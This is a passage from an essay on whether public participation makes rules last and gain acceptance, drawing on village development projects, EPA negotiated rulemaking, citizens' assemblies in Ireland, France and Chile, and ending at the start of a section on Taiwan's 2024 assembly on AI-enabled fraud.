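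Casey and colleagues consider it possible that Sierra Leone's facilities lasted because people look after what they have chosen. They contrast the facilities with wells that a European donor built in Kenya in the 1980s, nearly half of which had stopped working within a decade, though a cement floor is easier to maintain than a well. The control villages in Sierra Leone received no money, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the grants and the participation. A village whose district council had spent $5,000 on latrines without asking anyone might have kept them in use for just as long. GoBifo also continued to some extent after 2009. It gave another $1,300 each to 60 of the villages, and its staff were still on the government payroll in 2016.

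### Induced participation and local elites

GoBifo's committees included women and young men because an outside programme required it. *Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2013), which the Carnegie Endowment (2013) described as the most comprehensive and systematic review to date, calls this induced participation. It distinguishes this from organic participation, in which civic activists organise themselves to bring about change. As with the national strategies that lenders required for debt relief, people may take part just for show and stop when the funding ends.

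Mansuri and Rao's review found that most of the World Bank's own projects paid too little attention to local context and lacked the monitoring staff needed to learn from mistakes. When the World Bank announced the findings, Rao listed inequality, corruption and free-riding among the obstacles to organising a community. He thought participation worked best as "a sandwich", with pressure from residents below and supervision from above.

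Supervision is partly a defence against elite capture, in which richer or better-connected people steer a participatory process towards their own interests. Indonesia's village meetings looked vulnerable to this because they took about three hours and leaders made up much of the audience. Voting took about ten minutes. Olken expected that voting might give poorer people more influence. It seems to have done so for the women's project, where the vote made poorer hamlets more likely to win.

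But the type of project that won the women's vote moved closer to what village leaders wanted, although the evidence is borderline. Olken suggests that leaders had more influence over nominations in the poorer hamlets. Poor women could then vote for a project near their homes, but had less say over whether it was a road or a water supply. They were still more satisfied than women in villages without a vote.

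If that explanation is right, a vote can increase perceived legitimacy even when an elite shapes the options, which might benefit officials who control the shortlist. This is a version of the legitimacy-washing that Abiri warns about, except that here the participants made the final choice.

### From a village to a national rule

Olken's main finding was that people are more willing to accept a decision when they have had a direct say in it. This could plausibly apply to national rules, and the shortlist would probably matter there too. In one province, villagers knew before they nominated projects that there would be a vote. They nominated more roads, the most popular type of project, and fewer water and sanitation projects than villages that expected a meeting. National campaign groups would probably be even quicker to adapt their proposals to the process.

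The difference in scale makes it harder to compare these votes with public participation in AI rules. Each voter in Indonesia was one of about 800, choosing a project that might be built within walking distance. Nearly everyone Olken interviewed would have preferred a less useful project in their own hamlet to their favourite one elsewhere. Few people have such a direct stake in a rule for AI developers. Most villagers also voted, whereas a citizens' assembly needs acceptance from nearly the whole population, who did not take part.

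Technical difficulty also limits the comparison with AI rules. Villagers know which path floods, but even in village projects, participation may not help with technical questions. A 2004 study of 123 infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan by the economist Asim Khwaja found that participation helped only with non-technical decisions. This adds to the doubt that the public could help set a capability threshold for AI models.

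The biggest difference between a latrine and a rule on frontier AI is that the latrine has no wealthy opponents. Neighbours who wanted a road instead may be annoyed, but they gain nothing by knocking the latrine down, so it lasts as long as somebody maintains it. A rule on frontier AI has to survive pressure from companies that could save a great deal of money by weakening it. The closest thing to such a rule in Sierra Leone was the requirement to share decisions with women and young men. No company was lobbying against it, but by 2016 Casey and colleagues could find no clear difference in inclusion between villages that had followed the requirement and villages that had never had it.

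## Negotiated rules and public comment in United States agencies

Unlike most village projects, environmental rules in the United States have wealthy opponents. A refinery owner, for example, may face large costs under a new fuel standard and has lawyers who can challenge it. Federal agencies publish the date of nearly every formal step, so researchers can measure whether involving outsiders slows a rule down. Most of those outsiders represent organisations, however, so the results apply more to stakeholders than to ordinary citizens.

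### From proposal to court

Congress often writes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to fill in the details through rules. Under the ordinary procedure, set out in the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes written comments before publishing the final rule there. A company or campaign group that objects to the final rule can then ask a court to review it, usually within 45 to 120 days for an environmental rule. The judges may uphold the rule or send all or part of it back to the agency. Agencies have also invited written comments on AI policy, often without proposing a rule.

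Negotiated rule-making adds a stage before the agency proposes a rule. The agency sets up a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, from regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a draft, which needs every member's consent unless they all choose a looser standard. The agency typically publishes the agreed draft as its proposed rule, and the ordinary comment period follows. The agency can still change the text, and courts must not treat a negotiated rule more leniently than any other rule.

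Congress endorsed the procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and made the law permanent in 1996. Supporters expected that people who settled their differences at the start would produce rules faster and have less reason to sue.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both expectations on all 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies completed between 1983 and 1996, out of more than 47,000 final rules. Agencies had announced 67 negotiations. They abandoned 13 before any consensus could develop, and another 19 had not yet led to a final rule.

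### How long negotiated rules took

The Clinton administration's review of government performance reported that negotiation had saved EPA up to 18 months on a rule. It relied partly on a 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found that four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 for EPA's more substantial rules as a whole.

Coglianese found that all 12 negotiated rules EPA had completed took an average of 1,013 days, which reduces the time saved to about three months. Three more were unfinished. If EPA had issued all three at the end of 1996, the average would have risen to 1,129 days and negotiation would have saved no time.

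Even the three months may be an overestimate. Coglianese measured from the date EPA announced its plan to negotiate, while Kerwin and Furlong measured from the date a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system. For the four rules in both studies, Coglianese's later start shortened the average by 131 days.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rule-making, rejected these findings. According to Freeman and Langbein's *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), he argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. Harter calculated that negotiation cut EPA's rule-making time by about 32%.

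Much of this disagreement concerns two rules. The first protected farmworkers from pesticides and took 2,528 days. One of the parties left the talks, the committee never reached full consensus, and EPA issued a rule anyway. The second dealt with leaks from equipment at chemical plants. Its committee finished in about 14 months, but Congress then amended the Clean Air Act, and EPA made the agreement part of a much larger rule that took until 1994. The last three rows of the table show the average recalculated from Coglianese's dates.

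| EPA rules counted | Average days |
|---|---|
| More substantial rules of all kinds, begun 1986–89 | 1,108 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 |
| The same 12, ending the equipment-leaks rule when its committee finished | 898 |
| Without the farmworker rule | 876 |
| With both changes | 750 |

Making both changes gives a saving of 32%, the same as Harter's figure, although he may have calculated his differently.

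Coglianese rejected each change. He saw the farmworker rule as evidence that negotiation cannot resolve every conflict over values or science. He also pointed out that new statutes delay ordinary rules too, and that a committee's agreement is not a final rule. In his reply to Harter, *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) maintained that none of the criticisms undercut his findings.

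He is surely right about the farmworker rule. An agency deciding whether to negotiate cannot know which talks will collapse, so the average should include those that did. Harter has a better case on the equipment-leaks rule, because the committee did not cause the delay. If we change only that rule and add back the 131 days that the later start may have left out, the average is about 1,030 days. That would be a saving of less than three months, which is too small to mean much with only 12 rules.

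According to Freeman and Langbein, participants in negotiated rulemakings reported spending over 2,000 more hours of professional staff time than participants in ordinary ones. EPA's own staff accounted for most of the difference. Excluding EPA, the two groups spent similar amounts of time and money.

These figures disappointed the procedure's supporters, but they also give critics of participation little support. EPA included opposing interests in the negotiations and asked them all to agree, and its rules took about as long as usual. However, agencies tried to choose rules for negotiation that affected few parties and seemed likely to produce agreement. The ordinary rules also went through public comment, so the comparison cannot show how much faster a closed process would have been.

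### Who sued, and over what

Coglianese checked court records for 1987 to 1991 and found 411 cases challenging EPA rules, compared with 1,568 rules in total, a rate of 26%. Opponents had challenged six of the agency's 12 negotiated rules, or 50%. Officials and scholars had often repeated that opponents challenged 80% of EPA's rules in court. Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it.

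The 26% challenge rate includes many minor rules that EPA would never have negotiated. The rate was 35% for significant rules under two important environmental statutes, and 57% for those classed as major, mostly because they cost the economy over $100 million a year. Opponents challenged three of the four negotiated rules that were major. They also challenged three of the eight that were not, compared with 30% of ordinary rules that were significant but not major.

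Negotiated rules therefore did slightly worse in each group, but the numbers are tiny. If each of the 12 had a 35% chance of ending up in court, the chance of six or more lawsuits would still be about one in five. The data don't suggest that negotiation prevented lawsuits, and there are too few cases to show that it caused any.

Publicly endorsing a negotiated agreement did not always keep a participant from challenging the result. EPA negotiated a rule on asbestos in schools with a group that included the Safe Buildings Alliance, an asbestos industry association. The Alliance signed the closing statement and then sued, partly because the rule did not define a safe level of exposure.

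In other cases, the groups that sued had not taken part in the negotiations. Environmental groups worried that furniture makers would replace one hazardous coating with another, so the committee on wood furniture agreed to list other chemicals as "of potential concern". The furniture industry was not using those chemicals and had little reason to object. Three chemical industry associations that had no seat on the committee sued over the list.

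The negotiated rule on cleaner petrol was challenged repeatedly, although one report had called the agreement "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part in the talks, and Texaco both challenged EPA's plan to publish information about individual refiners. An association of tanker-truck companies, which had not taken part, objected to its members' liability for substandard fuel. Venezuela and Brazil won a ruling at the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners, and EPA had to revise it. Agreement among the car makers, fuel producers and environmental groups represented on the committee did not secure public support. Drivers complained about higher prices and said that an additive gave them headaches and dizziness.

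Harter argued that most of this litigation should not count against negotiation. Freeman and Langbein report his claim that no court had ever reviewed the substance of a rule that carried out a committee's consensus after the parties had agreed not to challenge it. On this view, people sued because EPA had departed from the agreement or because of something the committee had not negotiated. The drinking-water case fits his argument quite well, since a water suppliers' association that sat on the committee sued after EPA added a monitoring procedure that was not in the proposed rule.

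Coglianese replied that outsiders had sued over rules the negotiators found acceptable. In the equipment-leaks case, the chemical industry also objected to parts of the section the committee had negotiated. He thought negotiation created new things to fight about, such as who got a seat and what the agreement meant. An organisation that has made concessions to reach an agreement is also likely to be angrier when the agency changes that agreement.

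Harter's test leaves out most of the ways an agreement can fail in practice. The law requires the agency to take public comments after the committee has finished, and if the agency changes the text in response, it may break the agreement. If it promised the negotiators that nothing would change, the comment period would be pointless. Any process that bargains with stakeholders first and consults everyone else afterward has this problem.

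A rule can survive a lawsuit. Judges decided only two of the six challenges, upholding the asbestos rule in full and sending back one part of a rule on injecting hazardous waste underground. EPA dealt with most of the other complaints through settlements, revisions or further discussions. These rules remained in effect, but some of their requirements changed.

Negotiation did not always weaken a rule. In 1991 EPA proposed that a power station near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks outside the formal procedure, the groups and the station's owners agreed on 90%, averaged over a year. Five irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity had not taken part in the talks. They challenged the rule because they expected to pay more, but the court upheld it.

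### What the negotiators thought

Freeman and Langbein considered time and lawsuits less important than legitimacy. They used telephone interviews that Langbein and Kerwin had conducted with 101 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 in six ordinary ones. The researchers matched the two sets of rules on features such as subject, statute and depth of disagreement. They asked participants only about the rule they had worked on, so nobody had to say which procedure was better.

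Participants in negotiated rule-making gave it an average score of 2.1 on a scale from -5 to 5, significantly higher than the score participants in ordinary rule-making gave that process. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of issue, the participant's affiliation and how much their organisation gained from the rule. This agrees with Olken's finding in Indonesia that people were more satisfied with a decision when they had a direct say in it.

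Negotiators also reported learning more. When asked what they had learned, 62% mentioned new technical information, a better understanding of the issue or the positions of other parties, compared with 17% of participants in ordinary rulemaking. Nearly a fifth of the ordinary group said they had learned nothing new, while none of the negotiators did.

Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information for the talks, while state governments spent $2,260. About 41% of environmental representatives and 33% of small-business representatives thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of other business participants. Small businesses scored the process 2.5 points lower than EPA officials did, after adjusting for other factors. The gaps in influence and resources were similar in ordinary rule-making, so negotiation did not create them.

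Freeman and Langbein call the higher scores a "legitimacy benefit", and define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it. This is a narrow kind of perceived legitimacy. The interviewers did not ask anyone left out of the process, such as the truckers who sued over the petrol rule or the drivers who complained about it. Freeman and Langbein acknowledge that outsiders might consider a rule illegitimate even if insiders like it, and they knew of no study measuring the difference.

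The sample of insiders also had gaps. Coglianese notes that the researchers dropped the farmworker rule because they had trouble finding participants, and that only six of the 101 interviews concerned a negotiation that failed. The negotiated group included EPA staff, who gave the procedure its highest ratings, while the ordinary group included none. Controlling for affiliation should correct for most of this difference, but not for the missing views of people who were never interviewed.

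Coglianese thought agencies chose easier rules to negotiate, which would make negotiation look better than it was. But in the interviews, Freeman and Langbein found that negotiators described more issues, and more sides to each issue, than participants in ordinary rulemaking did. If the negotiated rules were more complicated, they might have attracted even more lawsuits without negotiation. However, people who have spent months negotiating can probably describe a dispute in more detail, even if it is no harder to resolve.

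### Whether ordinary procedure is too slow

Negotiated and ordinary rules each took the EPA nearly three years. Some scholars argue that ordinary rule-making has "ossified", meaning that layers of procedure have made agencies slow to regulate or unwilling to try. The law professor Thomas McGarity popularised the term in a 1992 article.

The argument is that opponents have a reason to submit many detailed objections, because judges may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious one. The agency then has to prepare an answer to each. Presidents and Congress have added other requirements, such as cost-benefit analyses. As each rule takes more work to defend, officials attempt fewer of them or rely on informal guidance, which is quicker to issue. In a 1990 book, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how the federal car-safety regulator shifted from setting standards for new cars to recalling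 defective ones, which was easier to defend in court.

Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee tested statistically whether procedural requirements slow or discourage federal rulemaking, an effect called ossification. In a 2010 article, they found that agencies still issued many rules, and fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even appeared to speed up some rules, although this effect weakened or reversed as a proposal got older. Their 2012 article examined Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1990, when procedural demands grew, and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification.

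Coglianese's figures agree with theirs in some respects. Agencies published 3,931 final rules in 1983, 3,762 in 1996, and at least 3,000 every year in between. His data also suggest that courts were a smaller threat than officials believed. Opponents challenged about 26% of EPA's rules. Judges decided about 29% of the challenges brought in the main appeal court for such cases, and challengers won at least partly in about half of those decisions. Multiplying these rates, which come from slightly different periods, suggests that judges ruled at least partly against EPA on about 4% of its rules. This estimate excludes concessions that challengers won through settlements.

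However, counting rules is a weak test of whether agencies have become unwilling to regulate. A rule on drawbridge hours counts as much as a national air-quality standard, and rules that officials were afraid to propose aren't counted, so an agency could publish many minor rules while avoiding the most controversial ones. Major rules were also much more likely to be challenged in court, and a rule that imposed large costs on frontier AI companies would probably be major. The tests are therefore evidence against the claim that procedure slows all rulemaking, but it may still deter the most important rules.

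Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, raises a different objection to procedure in his 2019 article *The Procedure Fetish*. He criticises the belief that adding procedures makes agencies more legitimate and protects them from capture. He argues that procedures give well-funded groups more opportunities to obstruct, and that people judge an agency partly by whether it gets anything done. An agency that fails to control pollution may lose their trust even if it consults everyone. In Scharpf's terms, Bagley is defending output legitimacy against excessive concern with process.

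The interviews with EPA's negotiators are a partial answer to Bagley's argument, because the negotiators cared about the process even after the researchers accounted for what the negotiators gained from the result. But the negotiators were specialists, and Bagley's argument is partly about a public that never reads the Federal Register.

The procedures that delay a new rule also make it harder to repeal. An agency that wants to withdraw a rule normally has to propose the change, take comments and justify its decision. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the car-safety regulator had not adequately explained the withdrawal, and the regulator adopted a new version of the requirement in 1984. This protection helps only if the rule is adopted, and a government can still stop enforcing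 it. Congress can also repeal it by passing a law.

### Survival after adoption

In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when, after they pass, they break up the interests behind the old policy and give other people a reason to defend the new one. Winning the vote does not achieve this, because the coalition behind the reform may dissolve while its opponents remain organised.

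Airline deregulation is one of his examples of success. In 1978 Congress began to remove federal controls on fares and routes, and the board that had set them closed a few years later. Airlines reorganised their networks and new companies entered the market. Restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding an agency and overturning the plans of firms that had adapted to its absence. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was less durable. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by closing many tax breaks, but Congress could still create new ones, and the lobbyists who wanted them remained. Later Congresses raised rates and added new breaks.

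If Patashnik is right, a popular process cannot preserve a rule that leaves its opponents strong and gives nobody else a stake in it. A rule made in private could last for decades if enough companies invest in complying with it. An AI law that required independent audits might gain defenders, because the auditors would depend on it for business. Developers that had already paid to comply might also object if the government excused their competitors.

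The process of adoption could still matter by influencing which duties go into the text and who gains from them, or by organising people who stay involved afterwards. EPA's committees did little to keep people organised, because they disbanded once the talks were over. Freeman and Langbein suggest that a committee might stay together until the agency issues the final rule, but even that would end just as the rule needed defenders. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relied on stakeholders during drafting.)

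To test whether participation itself makes rules last, we would need to compare rules that impose similar duties and create similar winners and losers, but that governments adopted with different degrees of public participation. If the more participatory rules lasted longer, Patashnik's account would be incomplete. If they lasted about as long as the others, participation might still be worth having for its own sake, but it would not explain why rules survive.

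## Citizens' assemblies and conventions in Ireland, France and Chile

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery and speak only for themselves, unlike most of the people who negotiated EPA's rules, who represented organisations. Ireland and France each gave such an assembly a subject that divided the country. Chile instead elected a convention to write a whole constitution, then put the draft to a binding vote.

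### Ireland's vote on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the mother's equal right to life (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In practice it ruled out almost all abortions, and only another referendum could remove it.

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, has set up assemblies on difficult questions since 2012, according to the Citizens' Assembly's official site. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) recounts that the first assembly helped bring about a referendum on same-sex marriage, which passed with 62% of the vote. In 2016 parliament asked a new assembly to consider the Eighth Amendment and several other subjects. A polling company picked 99 people at random, and Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court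 judge, chaired their meetings.

After four weekends on abortion, the members met on 22 and 23 April 2017 to vote. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) lists agreeing on the issues and the exact wording of the ballots among that weekend's tasks, so members had some control over the questions they voted on. In the first ballot, 87% voted against keeping the amendment in full, according to the anti-abortion group SPUC's *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*. They chose to replace it rather than delete it. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that they then voted 51 to 38 for a clause that would authorise parliament to legislate on abortion. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* reported that a majority also wanted abortion to be available with no restriction as to reasons.

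A parliamentary committee spent that autumn reviewing the recommendations and proposed a narrower law, allowing abortion on request only in the first 12 weeks. Early in 2018 the leaders of the two largest parties backed the change, though they gave their members a free vote. On 25 May, 66% of voters approved the Thirty-sixth Amendment, which replaced the Eighth with a clause allowing parliament to legislate on abortion. Parliament passed the law in December and services began in January 2019, about 20 months after the assembly voted.

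Ireland's abortion law has lasted fairly well. Its main provisions were still in place in 2024, when parliament added a ban on protests near clinics and hospitals. Access has been more limited than the law's text suggests, and an independent review in 2023 found that few doctors offered the service in some areas. The constitutional clause approved by referendum lets parliament regulate abortion but does not guarantee access, so a later majority could restrict it through an ordinary law.

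It is hard to say how much of this the assembly caused. The two-to-one result suggests that voters might have repealed the amendment anyway. The assembly probably had more effect on politicians, who had avoided the subject for years. They could now point to randomly chosen citizens who had heard the evidence and wanted to go further than most politicians did. But an Irish assembly's support has not always been enough. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, mention an assembly proposal for fixed-term parliaments that nobody acted on.

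### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. He asked its 150 members how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". According to Grist, they met about once a month for nine months, and Macron had pledged to send their proposals to parliament, put them to a referendum or enact them directly.

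The members heard from experts who disagreed with one another, and dozens more helped them draft concrete measures, according to IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. In *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), researchers who watched the debates describe a strong emphasis on consensus, with little room for dissent. In June 2020 the convention adopted 149 measures. One of the most contentious, a cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, still won 60% of the vote, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*. The emphasis on consensus may have given members little warning of how hard outsiders would fight some of their ideas.

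Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. The three he turned down included the speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers then negotiated over the rest with lobbyists, other stakeholders and members of the convention. The main result was the climate and resilience law of August 2021.

Estimates of how many measures got through intact range from about 10% to 20%.

| Count | Intact | Modified or weakened | Rejected or not carried out |
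|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Democracy Digest | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The lower figure, which would be about 15 measures, comes from Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* and covers the bill that the government sent to parliament and direct executive measures. The campaign group European Alternatives also counts 15. The higher figure, about 30, comes from *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, which counts what the government had carried out and concludes that the convention achieved more than people generally assume. The gap is therefore partly due to timing, and probably also to different judgments about when a measure has changed too much to count as the same one.

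Even by the more generous count, only a fifth of the measures were adopted in full. Neither count weights the measures by importance. The government preferred incentives to regulation, and its bill left out a ban on advertising polluting products and a tax on heavy vehicles. The members had insisted that their measures formed a package. If they were right, adopting the easiest fifth might achieve much less than a fifth of the emissions cut.

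Getting 20% of its proposals adopted intact and another 51% in modified form would normally be a fairly good result for an advisory body, but Macron had promised "no filter", so each modification looked like a breach. By March 2021, the researchers who had observed the convention thought the promise increasingly doubtful. Macron could not have kept all of it, since a president cannot make parliament pass a bill. But he could have sent parliament the members' own texts, and many of the changes came before the bill got there.

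### Chile's two rejected constitutions

Chile's constitution dates from the military dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet, although later governments have amended it heavily. Dissent's *The Referendum in Chile* recounts that, after mass protests in October 2019, political parties agreed on 15 November to a timetable for replacing it. A year later, over 78% of voters chose a new constitution and an elected convention to write it.

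Chile's convention had 155 members, many of them from outside the established parties. The public could also propose articles, and the convention had to consider any that collected 15,000 signatures. This was far more participation than Ireland or France had offered. The process ended in a binding referendum on 4 September 2022, in which 62% of voters rejected the draft constitution.

In *The Rechazo*, Fernández (2022), a member of the convention, asks how a country that had wanted a new constitution so badly could reject this one. Part of the answer may be that different people voted. Only about 51% of the electorate voted in 2020, when voting was voluntary. In 2022 it was compulsory, and Democracy Paradox's *Chile and its Constitution* (2022) puts turnout at around 85%. As a share of everyone entitled to vote, support therefore fell only from about 40% to 32%, while opposition rose from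 11% to 53%. Most of the new opponents could have been people who did not vote in 2020.

Even if every extra voter in Chile's 2022 referendum rejected the draft constitution, nearly a fifth of those who had earlier voted for a new constitution must not have voted for this one.

Commentators give several explanations for why Chilean voters changed their minds. *Chile's Failed Constitution* (2023) argues that the text was radical and out of step with most Chileans, the convention's members were amateurish, and President Gabriel Boric was unpopular. The Politic's *Rechazo* puts more weight on scandals that damaged the convention's reputation before anyone could read the final text. Jacobin's *Chile's Vote Was a Rebuke of the 21st-Century Left. Will We Listen?* (2022) denies that the draft was too far left and blames its emphasis on group identities. Supporters of the draft often blame false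 information. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) reports social media claims that the constitution would abolish private property and allow abortion up to the ninth month.

The second attempt helps test these explanations. In 2023 voters elected a new drafting body dominated by the right, and in December over 55% voted against its draft too. According to Sumability's *Chileans Reject Controversial New Constitution, Leaving Constitutional Question Unresolved Until 2026*, the vote had partly become a referendum on Boric. If his unpopularity had been decisive, a draft written by his opponents should have passed. A text that was too left-wing, or the right's lies about it, cannot explain the second defeat either, though both may have contributed to the first.

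The explanation that best fits both votes is that each draft went further than the public wanted, the first to the left and the second to the right. The first convention needed two-thirds of its members to approve each article, and the main right-wing list held only 37 of the 155 seats, too few to block anything alone. The second body needed three-fifths, and the right held more than three-fifths of the seats. Each time, one side could write the text without the other but needed the other side's voters to pass it. Another possible explanation is that people were tired of the subject by 2023, and two votes are not enough evidence to rule that out.

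Both defeats left the old constitution in force, so four years of work produced no new one. In a count of lasting rules, Chile's drafts therefore belong with the rules that never passed.

### Why the three ended differently

Ireland's assembly proposed changing one clause of the constitution. The French convention proposed 149 measures and the Chilean convention wrote an entire constitution, which gave almost everyone something to dislike. A narrow question seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee success. In British Columbia, an assembly considered only the electoral system, and voters defeated its proposal. Taiwan later chose a fairly narrow question for its assembly on AI deception.

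The bodies also had different links to parliament. Ireland's parliament had asked for the recommendations, and its committee reworked them into proposals that most members could support before the public voted. The French convention answered to the president. Chile's draft went directly from the convention to the voters. The parties that supported it agreed to amend its most controversial sections, as Fernández writes in The Nation, but by then the text was final, so the changes could only come after voters approved it.

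Politicians made commitments in all three countries. Chile's parties agreed on a procedure but remained free to attack the result, as many politicians on the right did. In France, the commitment was one man's promise. Ireland's party leaders committed themselves late, once they knew what they were endorsing, and that seems to have been more useful than an early promise to accept anything.

The cases differ less clearly in public awareness. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly, and around half could identify basic facts about it, such as the random selection of members. Chileans had to vote on their convention's draft, so they were very likely at least as aware of the convention as Irish voters were of the assembly, and greater familiarity may have hurt the draft. French voters had no say on the measures, so the government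 could drop a proposal without winning a public vote.

These differences mostly occur together, and the comparison covers only three countries. Ireland had the narrowest question, the closest link to parliament and the best-timed support from party leaders, so its success cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

### Whether outsiders accept the result

Even Ireland's assembly included only about one in 35,000 voters, so any gain in perceived legitimacy has to come mainly from people who did not attend.

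Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, doubt that governments can gain much from a better procedure. They ran 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and learned who had made it and whether it had gone their way. In nine others, they gave school classes an average of $290 and had them decide whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. Participants then said how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the decision.

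Getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance much more than the procedure did. The effect was more than twice as large in 26 of the 27 main experiments, and often many times larger. The last experiment used a random sample of 1,001 adults and a live controversy, whether towns should be able to ban begging. Liking the decision had an effect of 0.42 on acceptance, while making it by referendum instead of in the local council had an effect of 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

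In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got their way also tended to rate the process as fairer. This is a problem for any survey which finds that people who consider a process fair are more willing to accept the result, since some of them probably consider it fair only because they won.

Two of the experiments compared representatives chosen by lottery with elected ones. The lottery seems to have lowered perceived fairness in one and made no clear difference to acceptance in either. If assemblies do win people over, random selection alone is probably not the reason.

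Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, are more optimistic. They think participatory processes should be compared with how representatives normally make decisions, rather than with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. In all 12 experiments, which involved 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants rated participatory processes as fairer than representative ones, even when they disliked the outcome.

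The two sets of results are compatible. Werner and Marien measured whether people thought a process was fair. Esaiasson and colleagues agree that procedure affects this, but doubt whether thinking a process fair leads people to accept a decision they dislike. Werner and Marien's comparison is still sensible, because a government can change its procedure but cannot give everyone the outcome they want.

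Germann and colleagues tested that next step in Ireland, where people already knew what a citizens' assembly was. They asked 1,309 adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week, then described an imaginary decision, made by parliament or by referendum, that always went against the respondent's answer. Some respondents also read that a citizens' assembly had considered the question first, and that the final decision either followed or rejected its advice. The table shows how much each feature changed the losers' ratings, on scales from 0 to 10.

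| | Fairness of the process | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly, advice overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Some of the effect remains even among people who dislike the outcome. An assembly raised their acceptance from about 5.6 to 6.2 when parliament made the decision and followed the assembly's advice. This modest gain was roughly half that of a referendum. Almost all of it came from people with little trust in politicians, who are perhaps the people a government most needs to reach.

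Germann and colleagues conclude that assemblies help mainly when decision-makers follow their advice. This fits the disappointment in France, but the experiment can't fully rule out another explanation. Every respondent was on the losing side, so the assembly had always disagreed with them when its advice was followed and agreed with them when its advice was overturned. Some may have accepted the decision more readily because a group of ordinary people had studied the question and disagreed with them, and less because the government had listened.

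Losers were no less accepting when the advice was overturned, even by politicians, than when there was no assembly. But *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* cites a later study, by van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in which ignoring an assembly did leave legitimacy lower. None of Germann and colleagues' respondents read about a president who had promised to apply no filter, so breaking such a promise could do more harm than their figures suggest.

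People may also react less strongly to imaginary decisions than to real ones. In *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,777 people in Luxembourg after a real assembly of 100 residents and cross-border workers had made 56 recommendations on climate policy. They asked about five of the more ambitious recommendations, including higher carbon taxes and fewer livestock. Agreement with a proposal was the strongest predictor of accepting it. But among people who disagreed with a proposal, those who considered assemblies fair were more willing to see the government go ahead with it.

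This result is encouraging for supporters of assemblies, because the proposals were real and some would have cost respondents money. But it is weaker evidence of causation, because Paulis and colleagues did not assign anyone to a fair or unfair process. People who trust public institutions may think well of assemblies and also put up with policies they dislike.

Real assemblies may also resemble the population less closely than the ones in experiments, because people can refuse an invitation and those who accept probably care more about the subject. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* finds that even small biases in an assembly's membership reduce the gain in legitimacy, and larger ones can eliminate it.

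A more basic limit is that people can only give an assembly credit if they know about it. Germann and colleagues explained the procedure to every respondent before asking for a reaction, but about a third of Irish voters had never heard of their country's best-known assembly. The proposed world assembly on AI would have to become known even in countries that have never held a citizens' assembly.

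## Taiwan's assembly on AI deception and its 2024 fraud law

Taiwan moved much faster than Ireland, which needed about 20 months to get from its assembly's vote to a working abortion service. An online assembly discussed AI deception in March 2024, and by the end of July Taiwan had a new law against fraud. Audrey Tang, the digital minister who set up the assembly, credits the participants: "These were not my ministerial ideas." Tang also claims that the law nearly ended a wave of scam advertisements in which AI-generated celebrities recommended fake investments. If both claims are right, public participation can produce effective rules quickly.

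### One afternoon online

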